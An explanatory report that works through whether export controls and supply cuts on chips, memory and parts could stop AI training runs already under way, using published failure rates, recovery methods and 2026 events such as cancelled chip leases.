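# Can controls on the hardware supply chain halt AI training runs already in progress?

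## What does a training run need from the hardware supply chain, and when?

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. Very few companies make those chips, the memory inside them or the machines that manufacture them, and governments have used that concentration to influence who can build advanced AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It and several allies also control exports of chipmaking equipment and memory. Some proposals for pausing AI development worldwide rely on the same restrictions.

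These restrictions mostly affect goods that have not yet reached the buyer, while a training run in progress uses chips that have already been delivered. Whether a cut in supply can halt such a run before it finishes depends on what the run still needs from the supply chain.

### What a training run is

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. The model predicts a piece of text, and the software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats, often tens of thousands of times or more. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model, whether it is continuous or done in stages.

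AI chips are processors designed for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 and B300. No single chip has the speed or memory to train a large model, so developers network many of them into a cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips, eight to a server, on which a team pretrained a language model. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor that holds the weights and intermediate results. In every step, the chips compute a prediction, then work backwards to find how each weight should change. They combine their results and apply the same update everywhere before beginning the next step. Engineers call this synchronous training. One failed chip can hold up hundreds or thousands of working ones until the operator replaces it or rearranges the run to do without it.

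To guard against such failures, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's full state. *HobbyLM* (2026), a report on a small language model that trained for about 76 hours on four H200 chips, lists the contents as the weights and the state of the optimiser, the part of the software that decides how far each weight moves. The main phase of that run stopped at step 81,062 of a planned 95,367. The last phase resumed from the checkpoint at the same point in the schedule and changed only the data. A checkpoint of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is probably a thousand or more times larger than HobbyLM's 8.5-gigabyte checkpoint, but it serves the same purpose. Whether a run stops for an hour or a month, it loses only the work done since the last save, provided that somebody keeps the file and has suitable chips to load it onto.

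Large runs usually have several stages, starting with pretraining on a huge and varied body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that one project used about 35,000 chip-hours for continued pretraining, 17,000 for fine-tuning and 763 for the reinforcement learning run behind the released version. Frontier developers may divide their computing very differently, and they rarely publish such figures. Each stage starts from a checkpoint of the one before, so a run has natural stopping points between stages.

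Legal definitions of training do not always cover every stage. Estimates of training compute typically count only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all compute used to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning. Depending on its wording, an order to stop "training" could leave reinforcement learning untouched. It could also miss the long series of smaller experiments that precede the final run and together use more compute than the run itself (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

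The number of chips used in a training run varies widely. Arcee, a start-up, used 2,048 B300 chips for its largest model (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). At the frontier, OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more to come, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (2026).

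The durations of training runs vary less. A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the hardware behind AI, wrote in a comment on *empirical evidence against the longest training run* that recent large runs often take up to 90 days, and gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects this growth to end at around nine months, because chips and algorithms keep improving, and a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a longer run. If that estimate is right, a measure that takes a year to have any effect comes too late for almost every run under way when a government adopts it.

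### The supply chain, link by link

A chip passes through a long sequence of factories before it is used for training. The table follows the order of production and draws on Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* and on *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

| Link | What happens there | When a run needs it |
|---|---|---|
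| Chipmaking equipment | ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch the finest features onto silicon | Before the start |
| Wafers and fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading processors on discs of very pure silicon, typically 30 centimetres across | Before the start |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it | Before the start |
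| Packaging | TSMC joins the processor and its memory into one unit | Before the start |
| Servers and networking | Manufacturers mount the finished chips and add ordinary processors, storage and switches | Before the start, then for repairs |
| Data centre | The operator provides the building, cooling and power delivery | Throughout |
| Electricity | A grid or on-site plant supplies around 1,000 watts per chip, plus overheads | Throughout |

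High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. An HBM embargo would therefore reduce the supply of new chips, but it would not deprive a running cluster of memory. Each chip arrives with its HBM already bonded in place and uses that same memory until the chip fails or its owner retires it.

A training run in progress still needs spare parts from the factories. Chips fail often enough in large clusters that operators plan for it. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* used 60 of its servers for training and held three in reserve. Arcee's report says the company expected more frequent failures because its B300 systems were brand new, and that it designed its training software to recover quickly. Operators replace complete chips or servers, so they need finished units in stock and can't use wafers or loose memory stacks.

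A training run needs a continuous supply of electricity. Including servers, networking and cooling, the whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Cutting the power would stop a run almost at once, whereas export controls on chips would not.

### Controls on supply and controls on use

A supply-chain control restricts the making, selling or shipping of chips, memory, parts or chipmaking equipment. The main kinds are:

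- Equipment controls keep lithography machines and other tools away from chipmakers in a restricted country.
- Component controls do the same for HBM and for the processor dies that go into a finished chip.
- Chip controls require a licence to export AI chips above a set level of performance.
- Entity listings require a licence for sales to particular companies, which the government names.
- End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item, whatever its destination.
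- A chip production moratorium, which exists only as a proposal, would halt the manufacture of new AI chips altogether.

US rules measure a chip's performance mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

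Other measures act on chips in use. Governments can restrict remote access (the use of chips in a distant data centre over a network), and a cloud provider can close a customer's account. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of the chip or its firmware that reports, limits or stops its use. One such design is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence that the operator must keep renewing. A government can also order a developer to stop. End-use controls fall partly into both groups because they are export rules triggered by an activity. How far they apply after delivery is a legal question.

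### Flow and stock

A training run uses the installed stock of chips, meaning those already delivered and working. A supply-chain control cuts the flow of new chips from the factories.

The installed stock of AI chips and the quarterly additions to it are both large. They are usually measured in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing power as a multiple of an H100's. Buyers had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The computing power added each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips alone at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

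With a flow of that size, a cut in supply would slow the industry's growth sharply but have little effect on the existing stock of chips for a long time. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, many times the length of any training run. Growth would also continue for a while after the factories closed, because only 16 million of the 20 million chips sold are running. The rest are in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation, and they would still come into service unless a government blocked them separately.

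The case for governing AI through its hardware relies on control over both the supply of new chips and the chips already installed, which are easy to conflate. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, call computing power "excludable" because chips are physical goods that can be given to a particular actor or taken away. Withholding a chip requires the cooperation of a manufacturer or a customs office, which the industry's concentration makes easier to get. Taking one away requires authority over the data center that houses it. Ownership of installed chips is also concentrated, but among different companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These owners can intervene directly in a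 running cluster, while ASML and memory makers cannot.

Epoch AI believes that, with some engineering effort, developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. If a developer had counted on such a delivery, a cut in supply would affect the run while it was still in progress.

### The arithmetic of a run

The total computation in a run is the product of four quantities:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

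The result is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful work. It is below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for data, other chips and restarts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes 50% utilisation in its cost estimates. A more cautious assumption of 40% leaves room for failures.

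A 90-day run on 20,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, would use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This assumes each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that speed over about 7.8 million seconds (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million). At 1,000 watts per chip, the chips would draw 20 megawatts and the whole site about 40.

This run is substantial but well short of the frontier. It would use about an eighth of the computation behind xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its 20,000 chips would be little more than 1% of the capacity that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would prohibit any run above 10^24 FLOP, and this one would exceed that limit on its second day.

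Once a training run has begun, its chips are installed and their peak speed is fixed. Supply-chain controls can then affect the run only by preventing repairs or planned additions, and having fewer chips makes the run take longer. A 90-day run would take 100 days if it lost a tenth of its chips on the first day, or 135 days if it lost half of them on day 45. Both figures assume that the remaining chips can still hold the model and work as efficiently as before, which is true for modest losses but doubtful for severe ones.

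### Four outcomes

People who say a control would "stop" AI training may mean any of four outcomes, and the same example of 20,000 chips can illustrate each.

The run halts in the strict sense if the operator shuts the cluster down on day 45 and never resumes training. By then half the computation is done, and the developer still has the checkpoint, a partly trained model that may be useful. The halt therefore lasts only as long as something prevents the developer from loading the checkpoint onto a cluster again.

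On day 45, an interruption looks the same as a permanent halt. Ten days later, the operator reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the few hours of work lost since that save. The run finishes around day 100 and produces the model the developer planned.

In a slowdown, the cluster keeps running with fewer chips. If a tenth of the chips fail on day 45 and are not replaced, the remaining work takes 50 days instead of 45, and the run ends on day 95 with the same model it would have produced otherwise.

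Finally, the run may finish on schedule but have no larger successor. Suppose a new export rule blocks a shipment of 100,000 chips that the developer ordered for its next model. The current run is unaffected, and the developer keeps its 20,000 chips, enough for about four more runs of the same size every year. Big sites have far more capacity. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre of December 2025 could fit over 20 runs on the scale of GPT-4, a 2023 frontier model from OpenAI, into a month.

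A successor model can be better even if its training run uses no more computation, because algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. At that rate, a year after the blocked shipment, the original 20,000 chips could train a model in 90 days that would have required 60,000 chips when the shipment was blocked.

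## Would a run already under way stop if no more chips or memory arrived?

A run already under way would probably not stop. Suppose that on the first day of a 90-day run, all deliveries of chips, memory and spare parts to the data centre stop. The installed chips keep working, but some fail and the operator can't order replacements, so the cluster shrinks and the run takes longer. At the failure rates that large operators have published, the run would finish about a day late, or about a week late on pessimistic assumptions.

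The main exception is newer systems that link 72 chips in one rack, where a single failure can idle the other 71. If nobody repaired or rearranged those racks, a 90-day run might never finish.

### What fails, and how often

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a run that used 16,384 H100 chips, lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, HBM faults 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

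Meta has since published figures from a training job on about 32,000 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions. HBM caused the most, 155. Faulty chips caused only 50, which the team attributes to fixes for specific faults and to aggressively isolating malfunctioning chips.

Memory fails when stored bits flip. Error-correcting codes can repair a single flipped bit but not every pattern of errors. When an error can't be repaired, the chip's driver software retires the affected region of memory and the training program on that chip usually crashes. The rest of the memory often remains usable, as *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) explains. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because each H100 has more memory.

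Chips can also overheat, lose contact with their server or produce wrong results without reporting an error. This last problem, called silent data corruption, can take days to trace. In the newer Meta job, just seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical faults of this kind.

Individual network parts are reliable, but a large cluster has many of them. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a server and a switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour. Actual networks seem to do better. The Llama 3 run had 35 switch and cable failures, which would amount to about one every six hours if scaled up to 100,000 chips. A modest store of spare cables, transceivers and switches would be enough to replace parts failing at that rate.

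Power supplies rarely interrupt a run. Meta recorded three such failures in the 54 days of the Llama 3 data, across roughly 2,000 servers. Problems with the building are more common. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, 2026) sorted the repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 chips and attributed 41% to hardware, 46% to software and 13% to the facility or its environment. They also built a system that looks for early signs of memory, power and heat faults. It missed many faults, but for those it caught, the median warning came 17 to 36 hours ahead, depending on the type of fault, which gives an operator time to move work off a chip before it fails.

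For a supply cut, the number of interruptions matters less than the number of parts that never work again. These are very different:

- Restarting on the same hardware resolved 23% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 256 chips in which restarts could resolve 73%.
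- *From Detection to Recovery*, the report on a 504-chip cluster, lists 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of them produced an error code from the chip. All ten codes belong to types that Nvidia's guidance treats with a restart, a reset or a reboot.

### How a run recovers

After a failed chip has stopped a synchronous job, recovery takes four steps:

1. Monitoring software finds the faulty machine.
2. The operator's software removes that machine and brings in a spare, or keeps it if the hardware still works.
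3. Every machine restarts the training program and reconnects to the others.
4. The machines load the last checkpoint and repeat whatever work they had done since.

Recovery is quick on a small cluster. Kim and colleagues measured 88 seconds on 64 A100s using two existing methods for fast recovery, and repeating lost work took 53 of those seconds. On 10,000 chips, conventional recovery often takes more than ten minutes, according to Wan and colleagues. Their system keeps copies of each checkpoint in the memory and on the disks of other machines in the cluster, so a restart doesn't depend on remote storage. With this system, a three-month job on 9,600 chips was training usefully for up to 97% of the time.

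Automatic retries don't always get a job running again. The operators of the 504-chip cluster analysed 12 sequences of retries, totalling 73 attempts, and only a third of the sequences succeeded.

Larger runs lose more time to failures. Salpekar and colleagues found that a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and need about ten minutes to recover, leaving 44% of its time for training. They therefore divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips and gave each group its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue training. This raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

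Developers already schedule for these interruptions, which happen whether or not new chips arrive. A supply cut adds only the loss of machines the operator would otherwise have replaced.

### How long spares would last

*LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-chip run with four spare servers for 60 working ones, close to the three for 60 in the 504-chip cluster. ByteDance keeps proportionally far fewer, with four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. Wan and colleagues set that number by estimating how many machines are likely to fail on the same day and holding enough spares to cover 99% of cases.

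Pools of this size last only if repaired or new machines keep arriving. If chips failed at the rate in the Llama 3 data, each failure put a whole server out of use, and nobody repaired anything, the pool of three would last less than four weeks and the pool of four about five weeks. ByteDance's four machines, which hold 16 chips each, would be used up in about a day.

Some operators hold more spare chips. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues ran a cluster of 128 second-hand chips for a year, with 10% extra chips to keep it reliable. For *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a US research supercomputer. They projected that, to absorb chip failures, larger systems would need 5% to 20% more capacity than their jobs use. An operator who expected a supply cut could also build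 up a stockpile, or take servers from less important work in the same data centre. A company that trains models usually has many other chips running experiments or serving customers.

A run can continue after its spares run out. The operator can restart it from a checkpoint on fewer machines, each doing slightly more of the work.

### How late the run would finish

A simple formula gives the delay for a run with no spares and no repairs. Let L be the rate at which chips fail for good, as a fraction of the working chips per year. Let T be the time in years that the run would need at full strength. If the run starts with N chips, then after t years N × e^(−Lt) of them still work. Adding up the work of the surviving chips over time gives:

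work done by time t = N × (1 − e^(−Lt)) / L

The run is finished when this equals N × T, the work that the full cluster would have done in the planned time. Solving for t gives:

finishing time = −ln(1 − LT) / L

For small losses, the delay is roughly L × T² / 2, so a run twice as long is delayed about four times as much. The formula also assumes that the remaining chips work as efficiently as before, but an operator may have to leave a few idle to divide the rest into equal groups.

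The most widely quoted value for L is 9% a year. A news story on SpaceDaily presents it as a finding of Meta's Llama study, and it's easy to check. The 148 chip faults and 72 HBM faults add up to 220 among 16,384 chips, or 1.34% in 54 days. Over a full year that comes to 9.1%. (Meta's table is slightly inconsistent, because it lists the 148 chip faults as 30.1% of all interruptions, which would be only 126. With that number the annual rate is about 8%.)

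The 9% figure counts every one of these faults as a dead chip. A restart or reset fixes many of them, so the rate of permanent loss was probably well below 9%, at least for these two kinds of fault.

The newer Meta data implies a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so 678 interruptions correspond to about 72 days if each server holds eight chips. The 205 chip and HBM faults in that time work out to about 3% a year. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the servers' internal connections, and some of these involved AI chips. Counting all 122 as dead chips would raise the rate to about 5%.

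*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If an operator could repair none of them, the annual loss rate would be 24% to 60%, so 50% is a reasonable pessimistic case.

The table shows the delay for a 90-day run and for a nine-month run, which is about as long as Epoch AI expects training runs to become.

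| Assumption | L per year | Delay to a 90-day run | Delay to a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Meta rate, each fault costs one chip | 3% | 8 hours | 3 days |
| Llama 3 rate, each fault costs one chip | 9% | 1 day | 10 days |
| Pessimistic rate | 50% | 6 days | 10 weeks |
| Llama 3 rate, each fault idles an 8-chip server | 72% | 9 days | 17 weeks |
| Llama 3 rate, each fault idles a 72-chip rack | 648% | Never finishes | Never finishes |

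The fourth row matters because chips usually sit eight to a server and operators often remove the whole server when one chip fails. Doing so multiplies the loss rate by eight. Even so, a 90-day run on 20,000 chips would finish on about day 99. A stock of spare servers equal to 10% of the cluster would cut the delay from nine days to about two.

These figures also assume that supplies stop on the first day. If they stopped on day 45, halfway through the run, a loss rate of 9% would delay the end by about six hours, and a rate of 50% by about a day and a half.

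New hardware might fail more often. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced AI chips, reports frequent disruptions and a notable share of failures that its engineers couldn't classify. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned collection of notes, attributes to the analyst Dylan Patel a claim that 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to go back to the manufacturer after deployment. The notes describe these as early failures that testing can screen out. The claim is second-hand and may be wrong, but even if 15% of the chips in a cluster died on the first day and nobody replaced them, a 90-day run would take 106 days.

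But old chips seem to last. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, although Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020. Google has said that some of its chips are still in full use after eight years. Companies have an interest in making such claims, because longer-lasting chips make their investments look better. Still, a run of a few months doesn't need chips to last nearly that long.

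### When one failure idles a whole rack

The last row of the table has a different result because of how large models use closely linked chips. In tensor parallelism, developers split each layer of the model across a group of chips, which exchange partial results many times in every training step. If one chip drops out, the others in its group can't complete the layer.

For years these groups had at most eight chips, because only chips in the same server had fast enough connections. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 chips in one rack. That makes training faster, but one failure can affect many more chips. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) studied a cluster of about 32,000 chips in groups of 64. When 0.1% of the chips had failed, between 6% and nearly 10% of the cluster stood idle.

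If supply were cut, idle racks would accumulate. A rack of 72 chips, each with a 9% annual chance of failure, has about 6.5 failures a year. If the first failure puts a rack out of use for good, half of the racks are gone after 39 days, and the total work the cluster can still do equals 56 days at full strength. The 90-day run would never get past about 63%.

This result depends heavily on the failure rate. At the 3% suggested by the newer Meta data, the same run would finish, but more than five weeks late. Neither rate comes from 72-chip racks, which have parts that older servers lack. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the copper backplane connecting the chips was still unreliable, even after extensive testing. At the time, nobody had completed a large training run on these racks. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra on Grace Blackwell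 chips, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster with about 83,000 GB200s.

In practice, no competent operator would leave 71 working chips idle for the rest of a run. Operators can avoid this in at least three ways without new chips.

A developer can plan the run around 64 chips in each rack and keep the other eight as spares. If 9% of chips fail a year, the average rack would use up its spares in about 16 months, and almost none would run out within 90 days. Spares help less if each failure takes out a whole board of chips. With four chips to a board, the third failure would disable the rack. About a fifth of the racks would be disabled by day 90 without any repairs, and the run would finish roughly eight days late.

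A run that started on all 72 chips could also switch to 64, but it would lose a ninth of its speed. If it switched on the first day, it would take 101 days.

Technicians can take working parts from one damaged rack and use them to complete others. A cluster of 20,000 chips has about 278 racks and, at the 9% rate, would lose around 440 chips in 90 days, or about six racks' worth. If the operator used six racks for parts, it could keep the other 272 complete, and the delay would fall back to about a day. At this rate, half of the chips would take nearly eight years to fail, and the operator would probably have retired the cluster by then.

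The method is limited because each swap takes time and skilled staff. Moving chips also might not fix a worn connector or a faulty backplane, and those parts could run out before the chips do.

Software can also work around missing chips. Arfeen and colleagues designed a method that lets a group of 64 chips keep training after losing two, by giving the remaining 62 a smaller share of the data. In simulations, training slowed by only about 3% even when an unusually large part of the cluster had failed. Their system also assigns damaged racks to the same copy of the model, so that further failures are less likely to affect healthy copies.

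A cruder, slower option is to divide the model among groups of eight chips instead of larger groups. For a model with 480 billion parameters on about 32,000 chips, Arfeen and colleagues found that chips linked in groups of eight ran about a fifth slower than chips linked in groups of 32. A 90-day run that had to work this way from the first day, and lost eight chips with every failure, would still finish, but it would take about 130 days.

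Operators normally rely on repairs as well. Arfeen and colleagues assume that a hardware failure takes three to five days to fix, but note that this may be too short for chips in high demand. They calculate that without their method, a job on 32,000 chips in groups of 64 would need about 2,500 spare chips, or 7.6% extra, to keep running at full strength. If supplies were cut, some failures that normally take days to fix would become permanent losses, so an operator would have to start swapping parts and regrouping jobs early. Large developers with experienced engineers could probably do this. A smaller company that depends on its vendor for repairs might lose much more time.

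A vendor that stops supplying spare parts could also withdraw software support, which would be a control on the use of chips.

### Memory controls and the shortage of 2026

Cutting the supply of HBM would affect a running cluster even less. HBM comes bonded into each chip, so technicians who can't clear a memory fault replace the whole chip or the server around it. An HBM embargo would therefore affect a run only by reducing the supply of replacement chips, which the calculations above already assume is zero.

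For chipmakers the effect is immediate, because without HBM they can't finish even the processors that they have already made.

Servers also contain ordinary memory, called DRAM, and solid-state drives. Technicians can replace both, so a run needs some spares, but not many. Faulty server memory caused two of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 data and two of the 678 in the newer job. Drives caused three in the Llama 3 data and 30 in the newer job, where a growing number of the drive failures came from a firmware bug that new drives with the same firmware wouldn't have fixed.

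Drives can fill up as well as fail. At ByteDance, insufficient disk space accounted for 5% of training incidents over three months and faulty disks for 0.1%. An operator who couldn't buy more drives could delete old checkpoints to make room, since a run needs only its most recent checkpoint and perhaps a few earlier ones in case something goes wrong.

The memory market of 2026 is a partial test of this. Demand for AI chips has caused a shortage of both HBM and DRAM. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, describes shortages across industries. In June, an industry coalition asked the US government for urgent action. *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (Uko, 2026) lists cars, medical equipment and telecommunications among the sectors facing higher prices. By November, the prices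 of graphics processors had risen sharply too, according to *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026).

For AI developers, the memory shortage has mainly delayed new systems. Michael Dell, whose company builds AI servers, warned in October that the shortage could get worse in 2027. HardverFokusz.hu's *Dell* (2026) reports that Dell has about $95 billion in orders for AI servers and that memory supply limits how fast the company can fill them. New memory factories may not reach full capacity until 2029 or 2030. A developer waiting for these servers may have to postpone a run or start it on fewer chips.

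There is no public report of a training run stopping because of the memory shortage. That fits the failure data, but it is weak evidence because a developer would have little reason to announce a stoppage. The shortage has also raised prices and lengthened waits without cutting anyone off completely, so a company in the middle of an expensive run could still buy the few memory modules and drives it needed.

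## Which training runs does a cut in supply catch?

A cut in supply affects training runs that need chips not yet delivered. Most of these runs have not started, such as the run for a developer's next, larger model or a run planned for a rented cluster still under construction. A run in progress can be affected only if its plan calls for more chips than it already has.

In November 2026, a series of US restrictions caused Chinese companies to lose several large deliveries and leases within a few weeks. According to published accounts, the companies expected to use this capacity later.

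### A successor with no new chips

If the developer of the 90-day run on 20,000 chips wants its next model to use four times as much computation, the new run would take 90 days with 60,000 more chips and 360 days without them. If nobody replaced failed chips, the 9% annual failure rate from the Llama 3 data would lengthen the 360-day run to about 377 days.

Successors of this size have become routine because the world's stock of AI chips has grown. If the stock has grown as fast as the quarterly additions to it, it will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. A developer with a constant share would have four times as much computing power after about 18 months.

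Few developers would choose to wait 360 days for one run. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, any run longer than about 332 days (one year divided by the natural logarithm of 3) would achieve less than one that starts later and finishes on the same day. A developer without new chips would therefore look for ways to shorten the run.

| What the developer does | Chips | Computation compared with the first run | Length of the run |
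|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at once on the same chips | 20,000 | 4 times | 360 days |
| Moves 20,000 chips from other work | 40,000 | 4 times | 180 days |
| Moves 60,000 chips from other work | 80,000 | 4 times | 90 days |
| Waits a year for better algorithms | 20,000 | 1.3 times | 120 days |
| Waits a year and moves 20,000 chips | 40,000 | 1.3 times | 60 days |

The last two rows are the least certain. Across Epoch AI's plausible range for algorithmic progress, the 120-day run could take anywhere from 60 to 180 days. Waiting also puts the developer at a disadvantage that the table leaves out. It gets its model a year late, and by then its rivals have the same algorithms and more chips.

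### Chips from other work

A developer may have 20,000 or 60,000 chips to move, depending on how it divides its computing among final training runs, experiments and serving users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Final training runs accounted for less than half of the $5 billion.

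A developer with 100,000 chips and the same split would have about 70,000 for research and training and 30,000 for serving users. If its final run used 20,000 of the 70,000, the other 50,000 would run experiments. The developer could double the size of the final run by moving two-fifths of the experiment chips to it. To quadruple it, the developer would have to stop every experiment and take a third of the chips that serve users.

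The OpenAI estimate is two years old, and at some companies serving users now competes hard with training for chips. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscribers because requests had nearly reached its cluster's capacity, according to Huxiu's long Chinese essay *中国AI大迁徙* ("China's great AI migration", 2026). Huxiu also reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 200 million daily users, and that such demand is taking chips away from training and slowing the release of flagship models in China. In a shortage, companies may therefore move chips from training to serving users, rather than the reverse.

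Moonshot found a partial way around this. K3's weights are public, so cloud companies can run the model on their own chips, and Moonshot has been talking with several American ones about sharing the revenue. Every customer these companies serve leaves more of Moonshot's chips free for other work.

Not every spare chip is useful for training. Chinese local governments and companies announced more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 were operating by the end of 2024. Huxiu reports that many stood idle while developers searched for chips, because the centres' hardware was old, scattered and not networked into large clusters.

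### Runs that expand and clusters under construction

Some developers plan to add chips in the middle of a run, and a cut in supply can disrupt such a run after it has started. Suppose a developer starts a 90-day run on 20,000 chips and expects another 20,000 on day 30. If a new control blocks that delivery, the run takes 150 days. The developer could also stop on day 90 with 60% of the planned computation and release a weaker model. Either outcome would set the developer back much more than the delay of about a day that failed chips would cause.

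A cut in supply can also delay a run that is done in stages. A developer might pretrain a model on its own chips and plan to rent a second cluster for reinforcement learning. If the second cluster never becomes available, the developer still has the pretrained checkpoint and can do the reinforcement learning on the original chips. The model comes out later, and the next run has to wait for those chips too.

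A rented cluster that is still being filled is more exposed to a cut in supply. If 8,000 of 20,000 chips have arrived when shipments stop, a run planned for 90 days would take 225 days with only those chips. The tenant has probably not begun training and may prefer to look for another cluster. Data centre companies also borrow heavily to buy chips, so a rule that worries their lenders can stop construction even if the chips could still be shipped.

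### Cancelled leases and halted shipments in November 2026

Chinese developers have rented much of their advanced computing abroad because US rules keep the best chips out of China. They dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). That market came under pressure from several sources in November.

The largest single loss was Tencent's five-year lease with Oracle, which would have given it the use of about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported on November 4 that Oracle had cancelled the lease (Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*). It was worth an estimated $7 billion, with about 30% due upfront. US officials had raised concerns with Oracle, and officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had urged Tencent to support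 Chinese chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The lease was for future capacity, and Stan mentions no training run in progress.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on November 18 that the training timelines for its next models would probably change, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). He was speaking about a new US rule that took effect the next day. The rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to several countries and for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies.

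Nvidia then went further than waiting for licences and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on November 26. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The halt applies to servers not yet delivered, and the story doesn't mention any interrupted training run.

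Supply controls could have a side effect on chips already in use. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If an operator sold chips that a tenant was training on, the run would stop or move. The chips would still work, so the cause would be the operator's decision to sell them.

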